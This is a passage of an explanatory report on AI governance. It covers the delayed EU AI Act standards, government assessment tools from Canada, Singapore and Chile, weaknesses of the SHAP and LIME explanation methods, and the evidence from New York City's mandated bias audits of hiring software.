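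EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first of the requested standards to appear. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, though the Parliament's briefing dates its publication to October, when it gained legal effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. The other requested standards were still in development that month. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, over which it gained enforcement powers in August 2026, and relied on a voluntary code of practice.

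Meanwhile, the EU changed the law through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun.

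| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU law already regulates | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### Was the delay justified?

The practical case for waiting is that providers would otherwise have had to comply without knowing what evidence would be enough. Each would have had to devise its own way to show compliance, and assessors would have had to judge methods they could not easily compare. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

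But waiting also leaves the people these systems assess with less protection. If a hiring program wrongly rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the Act's accuracy and robustness requirements will not protect that applicant, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects for the opposite reason, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo contends that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and give companies more time without fixing this, so companies will face the same excessive requirements in December 2027.

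The delay will help only if the standards arrive early enough for companies to apply them. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that CEN and CENELEC expect several of them only by April 2027. That would leave about eight months before the first new date, and the Commission still has to review each standard before citing it in the Official Journal. The Commission is drafting guidelines in case the standards are late again. These could explain what the law requires but would not give companies the presumption of compliance that comes with a cited standard.

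### The faster drafting procedure

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would then go to the relevant working group for final comments and to a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies and other interested parties can respond. If the enquiry result was positive, the draft would skip the usual formal vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version.

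CEN and CENELEC defend this as a temporary way to balance speed with openness, and say that they consulted groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. The enquiry also lets outsiders read and comment on the drafts. But if someone finds a serious flaw during the enquiry, the standard could still come out with the flaw in it, and companies could rely on it until the next version is published. The Commission can refuse to cite a flawed standard, and the Parliament and member states can object after citation, but these checks come late, when rejecting a standard would cause another delay.

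### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of the AI standards. It wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants disclose which clients they represent. It also wants meeting minutes made public. It argues that the public should know who writes the standards because they affect fundamental rights and have legal force.

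The Commission replied that the work needs technical and industrial expertise and that private companies are the main users of standards. It cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's members. The group for small businesses leads the working group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade unions' group leads a task force on inclusiveness, and the consumer group has experts in every working group.

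These facts weaken the claim that industry has the committee to itself, but they do not show who has the most influence. The Commission says it holds no official statistics on members' interests, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Outsiders therefore cannot check the survey's categories or whether an "independent" expert consults for a technology company. A headcount also does not show who has time to write the text. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and high costs make it hard for the groups representing consumers, workers and others to take part, even with EU funding.

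The Commission also argued that draft standards are not yet part of EU law and that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. However, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. Publishing affiliations would be an easy first step, since it would let outsiders check the claims about balance without slowing the drafting.

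## Assessment tools published by governments and the methods inside them

Europe's standards are not ready yet, but governments elsewhere have published tools that agencies and companies can already use. Canada has a questionnaire whose score determines a department's duties, Singapore offers testing software, and Chile has added AI requirements to its government purchasing rules. All three turn broad aims such as fairness into specific questions and measurements. If the measurements are poor, these tools give false reassurance backed by a government.

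### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they begin designing an automated decision system, and again before they put it into use. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps a department takes to mitigate it.

Each answer has a point value. *Risky Analysis*, the non-profit World Privacy Forum's review of official tools (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), gives an example from Canada's immigration department. The department answered that a program for sorting visitors' applications would replace human judgement, and that answer added four points.

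The table gives invented scores for a program that would sort disability benefit claims.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 92 |

The department then works from the score to its duties:

1. The risk score is 92 out of 169, or 54%. This is in Level III, high impact, which runs from 51% to 75%.
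2. The department earns 62 of the 77 points for mitigation, or 81%. Because this is at least 80%, it may deduct 15% from its risk score, which leaves 78.2.
3. The final score is 46% of the maximum, so the system moves down to Level II, moderate impact.
4. Systems at Level II and above need peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the department to publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use.
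5. Some duties apply at every level. The department must consult its lawyers, test and monitor the system's results, and give people a way to challenge decisions.

With one fewer mitigation point, the department would lose the whole deduction and the system would stay at Level III, where requirements for peer review and human involvement can be stricter. The mitigation points also don't have to address the main risk. Even if the main risk were the program wrongly delaying claims, a department could earn many points by protecting personal data.

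The rule for unknown answers is a more serious flaw. Officials who do not know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but on risk questions it counts an unknown risk as a low one. If this rule removed eight of the 92 risk points in the example, the score would fall to just under 50%, and the system would be rated Level II without any deduction for mitigation.

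In the Government of Canada's assessment tool, poor mitigation never raises a system's impact level. One of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system for managing claims that await recalculation, which scored 30 for risk and only 29 for mitigation. Because it was rated Level I, it needed no peer review, public notice or analysis of its effects on people of different genders, ages and backgrounds.

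### What publication has achieved

The best evidence that the Canadian process is useful comes from people outside government who read the results. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. They were immigration lawyer William Tao's main public source of information about systems that affect his clients. An analysis of effects by gender and age that came with one assessment helped lawyers discover that travel history and country of origin influenced how a program categorised applicants.

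The assessments cover only part of the government's AI. Das and Ahmed (2026) analysed 409 systems in Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025. The figures of 409 and 22 are from different dates, and the duty applies only to systems that make or support administrative decisions, so the gap between them does not measure non-compliance. Das and Ahmed argue that such registers are not neutral, because their design influences what officials have to account for.

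The quality of an assessment also depends on who fills in the form. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) argues that technical questionnaires like those in Canada and Brazil need AI experts, whom governments lack. But officials who oversee the Canadian process told Kaye that IT departments often completed the early assessments alone, and that quality improved when lawyers and subject specialists joined. These officials were judging their own programme, but their explanation is plausible because many of the questions are about people's rights and livelihoods.

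### Singapore's testing software

AI Verify combines a questionnaire with software that tests the model. A company loads a trained model and test data, and the software measures the model's outputs without examining its inner workings. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists tests of fairness, explainability and robustness for models that use tabular or image data.

The fairness tests compare eight rates between groups, including false positive rates and positive predictive values. As the court example showed, the groups usually cannot match on all eight, so a company must decide which differences matter.

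For images, the robustness test compares accuracy before and after damage such as blur. For tables, the software searches for harmful changes using only one method, a boundary attack, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

The company also works through 11 checklists with 85 criteria on matters such as human oversight, and the toolkit combines the answers and test results in a report. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* suggests that companies use test results to find gaps and to demonstrate responsible AI to their customers and others. These purposes can conflict, because a company that wants to impress customers has little reason to look hard for faults. The foundation accredits outside testing firms for 12 months at a time, and hiring one could reduce this problem.

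The toolkit's technical tests do not cover language models, which need separate software such as Moonshot, the platform used in the joint international tests. Companies can still complete a generative AI version of the checklists and receive a summary report. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, this report is evidence of the company's process rather than of how the system behaves.

### Chile's bidding template

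In December 2022, Chile's government purchasing agency, ChileCompra, issued standard bidding terms for AI projects, which public bodies had to use for about a year. The terms required fairness metrics and suggested ways to explain a model's decisions.

The guidance told the public body, not the vendor, to determine suitable metrics. Kaye praised this arrangement in an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*. Kaye said that companies know how their systems work and should take part, but that governments sometimes accept the companies' answers without question.

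In a later report in the *AI Governance on the Ground* series, Kaye (2024) describes how the terms worked at Chile's social security agency, where about 80 people had handled some 200,000 claims the year before. The agency used them to buy a model to speed up medical leave decisions and to commission an audit of another model used for mental health claims. Moya, the official in charge, found that the template gave more weight to price and competition than to a vendor's experience with bias or data protection. It also gave no guidance on how staff should use a model's output when deciding claims.

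Moya also worried that a reassuring fairness result could strengthen the case for removing people from the decision altogether. A low average risk of bias would be little comfort to someone who wrongly lost sick pay. But Moya thought the template had made vendors analyse their systems' effects and had justified spending staff time on ethical questions despite tight deadlines.

ChileCompra withdrew the compulsory 2022 terms in December 2023 because a new procurement law required changes. It published voluntary guidance instead, which it updated in March 2026. The OECD's entry on *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026) describes contract clauses on algorithmic audits and data protection that are recommended but not required.

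### The World Privacy Forum's review

Kaye and Dixon examined more than 30 official tools and related documents, and reviewed the 18 that fully met their definition of an AI governance tool. They checked whether each mentioned, recommended or included any of three methods that researchers had criticised. Two, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The third is any fairness measure derived from the four-fifths rule, which is an unreliable threshold even for the American hiring decisions it was written for.

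Seven of the 18 tools (39%) met this test. Canada's questionnaire did not.

| Tool | Methods found |
|---|---|
| Chile's bidding terms | LIME |
| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | Shapley values, the basis of SHAP |
| India's paper on responsible AI | SHAP, LIME |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore's Veritas | Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME |
| Singapore's AI Verify | AI Fairness 360, SHAP |
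| US Government Accountability Office's framework | AI Fairness 360 |
| OECD's catalogue of tools | 15 entries with one or more of the methods |

Aequitas, like AI Fairness 360, is a fairness toolkit. Both are in the table because each has a component based on research that used the 80% threshold. Kaye and Dixon write that six tools from national governments mention SHAP or LIME, but their table shows only four. Adding the development bank's handbook and the OECD's catalogue would make six.

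The review counted any tool that even mentioned one of the three methods it looked for, so the 39% figure does not mean that seven tools give wrong results. The US framework only named AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance, and that toolkit has dozens of metrics unrelated to the four-fifths rule. One of the Veritas documents warned that explanation methods can themselves introduce bias. AI Verify is a stronger case because its software runs SHAP on the user's model. The review could also have missed other problems, since it looked for only those three methods.

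### Changes since the review

AI Verify has partly changed. The feature list for version 2.0 does not name AI Fairness 360, and none of its eight fairness metrics is a ratio of selection rates. Version 2.0 still includes SHAP and a fairness assessment from Veritas, whose methodology referred to the four-fifths rule.

In *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, Andrews reports that the OECD agreed with the review's concerns. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, said that it could not vet every tool in the catalogue and did not endorse any of them. She said it was working on a way for people to report problems. That is a modest remedy for such a large catalogue, since it relies on users to notice faults that specialists can miss.

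Canada has revised its process for assessing automated decision systems several times. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) requires departments to approve and publish their final assessments, whereas the earlier text referred to completing and releasing them.

Kaye (2025) compared how people used the tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*. Kaye concludes that governments should assess their tools before release, but that some faults may appear only in use. Chile's experience supports this, because the effect of weighting price so heavily became clear when an agency had to choose a vendor. But much of the published evidence on these tools in use comes from Kaye's interviews with a few officials and lawyers, which show what can go wrong but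 cannot establish whether the tools reduce harm.

### How Shapley values divide the credit

SHAP adapts a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, known as features, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction. The credit for feature i is:

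φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of features, and the sum covers every group of features, S, that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in the group. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, so the last bracket is the change from learning feature i as well. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that feature i makes.

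With 20 features there are more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. It also has to fill in the features not in S, and how it does this can completely change the answer.

### A feature and its exact copy

Suppose a program scores benefit claims for risk using the applicant's income from tax records. The file also contains income from payroll records. The two figures are always identical, but the program does not use the payroll figure. One applicant's score is 10 points above average, entirely because of income.

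One version of the method, called conditional, estimates the missing features from the known ones. Another, called interventional, fills them in with values from other people's files, whether or not those values fit the known features. The table shows how far the expected score is above average in each case.

| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Tax income | 10 | 10 |
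| Payroll income | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

In the conditional version, whichever income comes first adds 10 points and the other adds nothing, so each receives an average credit of 5 across the two possible orders. The payroll figure gets half the credit even though the program never uses it.

In the interventional version, tax income adds 10 points in both orders and payroll income adds nothing, which correctly describes what the program uses. But to calculate these contributions, the software combines this applicant's tax income with other people's payroll incomes, creating files that could never exist. This doesn't affect the result here because the program ignores payroll income. If the program used both figures, the explanation would depend partly on how it handled impossible files, which nobody trained it on. A dishonest developer could also write a program that detected such files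 and produced unobjectionable results for them.

Both versions are correct answers to different questions. If the applicant's neighbourhood replaced tax income in the example, ethnicity replaced payroll income, and everyone in each neighbourhood belonged to the same ethnic group, the interventional version would give ethnicity no credit. A company could truthfully report this to a regulator even though the program would still give different ethnic groups different scores.

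### LIME's local approximation

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour nearby. The software makes many random variations of the input, records the complex model's output for each, and gives more weight to the variations closest to the original. It then chooses the simple model, g, that minimises:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

f is the complex model, z is one of the variations, and π(z) is the weight for closeness. Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the simple model simple, for example by limiting how many features it uses. If g is linear, its coefficients are the explanation.

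Suppose a model's risk score rises steadily until age 50 and then falls at the same rate. LIME would show that a higher age raises the score for a 40-year-old and lowers it for a 60-year-old. For a 50-year-old, the two slopes would roughly cancel out and the coefficient for age would be close to zero, even though age strongly affects the score. The result also depends on how widely LIME varies the input data. Because these variations are random, running LIME again on the same prediction can produce a different explanation.

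### Help for developers, evidence for regulators

The main defence of SHAP and LIME is that they help developers find faults. If an explanation attributed much of a prediction to the corner of an X-ray where hospitals place their markers, a developer would know to check whether the model was recognising the hospital instead of the disease. The developer could cover the marker and run the model again. A false lead would waste only a little time.

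This defence is sound, but it depends on someone checking the lead. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the scores meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular.

A regulator usually needs to know that a fault is absent, or at least rare. An explanation of one decision is little evidence about the others, and a feature given no credit in an explanation can still affect the decision through a substitute, as ethnicity did through neighbourhood. The company being assessed may also choose the version of the method, the comparison data and the number of samples, so it can pick the settings that make its product look best.

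Direct tests give a regulator better evidence. Changing the payroll figure alone and rerunning the program would show whether it uses that figure, and comparing scores across ethnic groups would expose the neighbourhood problem. An agency could also buy a simpler model. Kaye and Dixon cite research recommending that high-stakes decisions use models people can understand directly, when such models are available. People can understand Canada's own scoring system directly, because anyone with the answers and the points for each can recalculate the result.

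### Reading a model's internal workings

Newer interpretability research examines the activity inside a model instead of inferring the reasons for its behaviour from inputs and outputs. Researchers look for internal patterns that correspond to a concept, then change those patterns to see whether the output changes. Karvonen and Marks used this approach to study hiring bias and found that changing the patterns changed the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a SHAP score provides.

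Interpretability research can suggest what to test in an assessment and help confirm the cause of a known fault. It cannot yet rule out other faults, because researchers can interpret only part of what happens inside a large model, and the rest may contain a harmful pattern. Many of the public bodies and companies that fill in official assessments also lack the access to the model that this research requires.

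## Audits and what they can establish

Organisations that use official assessment tools usually answer the questions and run the tests themselves. An audit brings in someone independent of the people who built the system. An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor could see, who chose the criteria, and whether anyone has to act on the findings.

### From target to remedy

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a retailer's hiring program puts women at a disadvantage. The work has six steps:

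1. Choose the target. The auditor has to find out that the retailer uses such a program and whom it might harm. Outsiders may learn this only from complaints, news reports or incident databases.
2. Set the criteria. The auditor decides which groups to compare, which fairness metric to use and how large a gap counts as a failure.
3. Obtain access. The retailer might hand over its application records. If it refuses, the auditor could submit invented CVs.
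4. Test. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women reach the interview, the women's selection rate is 80% of the men's. Chance could explain a gap of this size among so few people, so the auditor needs more records.
5. Report. The auditor publishes the result, the method, the version of the program, and what they could not examine.
6. Force a remedy. A regulator, a court or an important customer makes the retailer fix or withdraw the program.

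Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022) define an AI auditor as someone who evaluates a system against specific criteria and provides findings and recommendations. Auditors can rarely enforce those recommendations themselves, so they depend on others to do it.

### Internal and external auditors

Internal auditors work for the organisation they are checking, but not on the team that built the system. They get better access and cooperation than outsiders and can find a fault before release, but their employer can keep the findings private. External auditors include journalists, academics, campaign groups and regulators. They can investigate a system that its owner would prefer them to ignore, but often see only its outputs. An outside firm hired to do the audit has access to the client's data, but also a reason to keep the client happy.

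People use the word "audit" for many kinds of assessment, and Birhane, Steed and colleagues call the field "muddled and imprecise" in *AI auditing* (2024). In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), Bogen sorts hundreds of assessment methods by how broad and how independent they are, and finds that each involves a tradeoff between access and credibility. Bogen warns that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks.

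Audits also differ in what they examine. A process audit checks whether the organisation followed certain steps, such as testing its hiring program for bias and recording the result. A results audit measures how the program affects applicants. The retailer could pass a process audit by documenting a large gap and leaving it in place. It could also pass a results audit even if nobody at the company would notice the program getting worse the following month. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is a process audit, whereas New York City requires employers to audit results.

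### Tools for each stage of an audit

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 audit tools and sorted them into seven stages. They also interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, news organisations and government agencies.

| Stage | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | 43 | AI Incident Database |
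| Identifying and managing standards | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Transparency infrastructure, run by a system's owner | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Data collection, independent of the owner | 42 | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets |
| Performance analysis | 116 | Fairlearn |
| Audit communication | 2 | Google's FACETS |
| Advocacy | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

The counts add up to 412, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. A summary elsewhere in the study gives slightly higher numbers for most stages, but the imbalance is the same. Standards and performance analysis have about five times as many tools as harms discovery, communication and advocacy combined.

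Even the stages with many tools have gaps. Seventy-five of the standards tools are statements of principle or similar documents, and only 8% include code or data. Only two of the performance tools are specifically for qualitative analysis. SHAP was the most popular performance tool on GitHub, but its scores are weak evidence that a system is free of faults.

Auditors also spend much of their time on work that none of the 390 tools was designed for. One government auditor said 90% of the job was working out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, whether it made sense to combine them, and what to measure.

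The shortage of communication tools is probably less serious than it looks, since auditors can write a report with ordinary software. Ojewale and colleagues also found no public registry of audit reports, and this gap matters more because without a registry outsiders struggle to compare audits or notice when one disappears. Their findings are dated and partial, since they searched mainly in English, stopped adding tools in September 2023, and recruited many interviewees through their own contacts.

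Auditors have more tools than before, but most still don't share a common method. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 audit practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% used a standard framework for the whole audit. Two auditors could therefore examine the same hiring program with different data and metrics and reach different conclusions. More than 65% of those surveyed also saw an unmet need for accountability, meaning a commitment by the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time.

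### What access allows an auditor to conclude

An auditor who can only send queries can still prove that a fault exists. If the same CV repeatedly scores lower under a woman's name, the auditor needs no further access to show that the name matters. A clean result is much weaker evidence, because by the rule of three, 300 representative queries without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%. The auditor also can't tell from queries how many real applicants a fault affects.

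An auditor with internal data, such as applications, scores and hiring decisions, can calculate selection rates and error rates for real people. Obermeyer and colleagues needed internal records to show that a health program underestimated black patients' needs. But the auditor has to trust the records. Practitioners told Ojewale and colleagues that companies often left out details such as how they had sampled the data or which version of the model produced it.

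Access to the model itself lets an auditor run far more tests, use its inner workings to find inputs that make it fail, and investigate causes. Karvonen and Marks needed this access to identify and neutralise the internal patterns behind hiring bias. The auditor would still need records and interviews to learn whether recruiters follow the model's scores. Internal documents can also help. When the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, it saw examples missing from the public version.

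More access does not always help auditors if the company controls it. One journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access can be a "trap" because the visitor sees so little, and that a system's outputs are what affect people's lives. Companies that let researchers query their platforms often first ask what the study is for, which gives the companies a chance to prepare.

### New York City's required measurements

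New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of mandatory audits. It bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public, and candidates have received certain notices, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP began enforcing the law in July 2023.

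Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to calculate each group's selection rate or, for a program that scores people, the share of each group that scores above the median. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, though other discrimination laws still apply.

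An impact ratio based on the median score can hide a large gap in selection rates. Suppose a program scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are selected at a quarter of the rate for men.

The rules also leave basic choices open. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the auditor or a standards body has to decide how to access the program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

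### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a program only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets any of these conditions. Of two companies using identical software, only one might need an audit because they give its output different weight.

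For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice about using such a program. Among the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

These low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no report might not use such a program, might have decided the law didn't cover it, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count employers that comply but not employers that don't. Of the 26 that replied to follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had chosen not to use its automated tools for jobs in New York.

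The study was done a few months after enforcement began, and its sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates. Later evidence also suggests that published audits are rare. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, in a search that ran until early November 2024.

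### Inside the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The two results are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, so a few low ones may be spread across many audits. Small groups can produce a low ratio by chance, so the 53% is not an estimate of how many programs discriminate.

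Missing data make even the reassuring ratios doubtful. In 83% of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter:

(known selected) / (known applicants + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (known selected + x) / (known applicants + x)

Here x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown, and the formula allows for the possibility that all of them belong to the group in question. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and the ratio of their rate to the men's would be 0.53 instead of 0.8. If all 50 were women and all advanced, the ratio would be 1.2.

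When Gerchick and colleagues applied these extreme assumptions to the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. Even under this milder assumption, many of the published ratios are not enough to establish whether a program meets the four-fifths rule.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the scores with a random number function, so they can't show how the program treats people. The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes little or none of its own data.

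### Weak enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had identified one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

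DCWP relied on complaints to find violations but received only two in the period (Hoodline, 2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached DCWP. A better hotline would solve only part of this problem, because applicants who don't know that a program scored them have little reason to complain.

The penalties may also be too small to persuade employers to publish their audits. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but a published audit with low ratios could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Auditors said in interviews that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The EEOC's retreat from the four-fifths rule may ease employers' fear of federal action, but not of private lawsuits.

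DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. Hoodline describes a bill that would also create an office to take complaints online and recommend enforcement. These changes should expose more defective audits. Employers that have decided the law does not cover them will be harder to reach, unless investigators examine how those employers actually use their software.

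### Payment and accreditation

Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the next contract after reporting unfavorable results. Wright and colleagues cite research on pollution control that found fabricated data from both regulated firms and outside auditors. One New York auditor awarded passes on various standards, even in audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a program. Either lenient auditing or clients withholding failed audits could explain this.

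Accreditation could set minimum standards for auditors' skills and independence, but ISO/IEC 42006 and the AI Verify Foundation's scheme each cover only one kind of auditor. A company can also still pick the accredited firm it expects to be most lenient. Regulators could prevent this by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund.

The rules for auditors will also depend on who writes them. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that traditional auditing firms, standards bodies and investors largely drive the audit market.

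The EU's AI Act will require outside assessment of some high-risk systems once its postponed duties take effect. The Digital Services Act already requires audits of very large online platforms. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that even together, the two laws will not create an audit system that includes researchers and civil society groups.

### Legal risks for outside researchers

Independent researchers avoid financial dependence on the company but take on legal risk. They often collect data by scraping websites, creating test accounts or asking users to donate their data, and a platform's terms of service may forbid all three. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with donated data. It suggested that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, but dropped the claim after the commission said it was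 inaccurate.

Auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that they also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law with no clear exemption for public-interest research. One journalist said that launching a single tool had required extensive legal help. The journalist thought an exemption would be more useful than the official access that European law promises, because platforms had always found ways to make such access useless. But an exemption would not give researchers internal data, so it would complement official access instead of replacing it.

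### Results that expire

An audit describes one version of a system over one period. If the vendor retrains the model or the employer changes the cut-off score, the selection rates may change the next day. An annual audit could then be out of date for most of the year.

New York's published audits rarely contain enough information to explain why ratios change from year to year. Because the audits lacked version numbers, Gerchick and colleagues could not determine whether changes between 2023 and 2024 came from the program or the applicants. Some 2024 audits seemed to reuse data from the period covered by the 2023 audits. They could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

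Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public repository, keep old audits available, and state the program's version and the dates of the data. Regulators could also require a new audit before the year is up if the program undergoes certain changes, such as retraining.

### False assurance and real change

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a harmful system look acceptable. In New York, for example, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not include the number of applicants in each group. Another audit there, based entirely on test data, marked every result green. Such claims can leave applicants worse off than no audit would, because they discourage further scrutiny.

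Outside audits have also led to improvements. According to Ojewale and colleagues, early audits of facial recognition and criminal risk scores fuelled campaigns that sometimes changed the systems. The predictive policing audits that Raman and colleagues cite had similar effects. These successes are few, and people are more likely to remember them than the audits that companies ignored.

The outsiders who ran these audits could choose their targets and publish without the owner's permission. In New York, employers decide whether the law applies to them, hire the auditor and control the web page where the report appears. Requiring audits does little to reproduce the outsiders' success if the audited company keeps that much control.

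Earlier research that Ojewale and colleagues cite found that auditors' concrete recommendations or demands strongly affect how companies respond. For instance, an auditor could ask the retailer to withdraw its hiring program until women's selection rate improves, which would give regulators and the public something definite to check.

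## Why companies lack dependable methods

Audits usually find a fault after a company has built or released a system. To prevent faults, companies rely on toolkits, checklists and tests, few of which come with evidence that they work.

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim et al., 2025) collects 226 tools from the English-language literature. Only 82 (36.3%) had any reported validation, meaning evidence that people can use the tool or that it has the effect its makers claim. Even a hypothetical case study or a test of the tool's code counted. Model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, performance and limits, counted as validated because of two hypothetical case studies. Later research found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy led people to overlook other harms.

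The other tools may still be useful. Outsiders may have tested some of them later, but Kuehnert and colleagues doubt that busy companies would look for such studies if a tool's documentation did not mention them.

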